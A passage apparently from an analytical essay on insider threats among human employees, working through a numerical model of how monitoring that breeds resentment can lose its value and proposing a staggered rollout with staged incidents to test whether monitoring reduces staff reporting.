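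However, this evidence concerns whether employees break rules themselves, which in Joshi and colleagues' formulas does not depend on the culture. The advice can change if the insider's motives depend on the defences. In the monitoring example, where the insider's penalty could be anything from 0 to 20, monitoring was worth 4.75 to the administrator. Suppose monitoring also makes the insider resentful, adding *b* to his gain from stealing. He then steals whenever his penalty is below 5 + 2*b*, and the value of monitoring falls to 4.75 − 0.8*b*. If monitoring costs 3, a *b* of about 2.2 is enough to make it not worthwhile. If it were free, *b* would have to be almost 6, which is more than he gains from the theft itself.

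None of these studies measured whether monitoring makes employees less willing to report a colleague. A company with many sites could find out by introducing monitoring at each site at a different time, as the restaurants did, and comparing how often staff raise concerns. Fewer reports might only mean that there was less to report, so the company would also need to stage some suspicious incidents and count how many staff reported.
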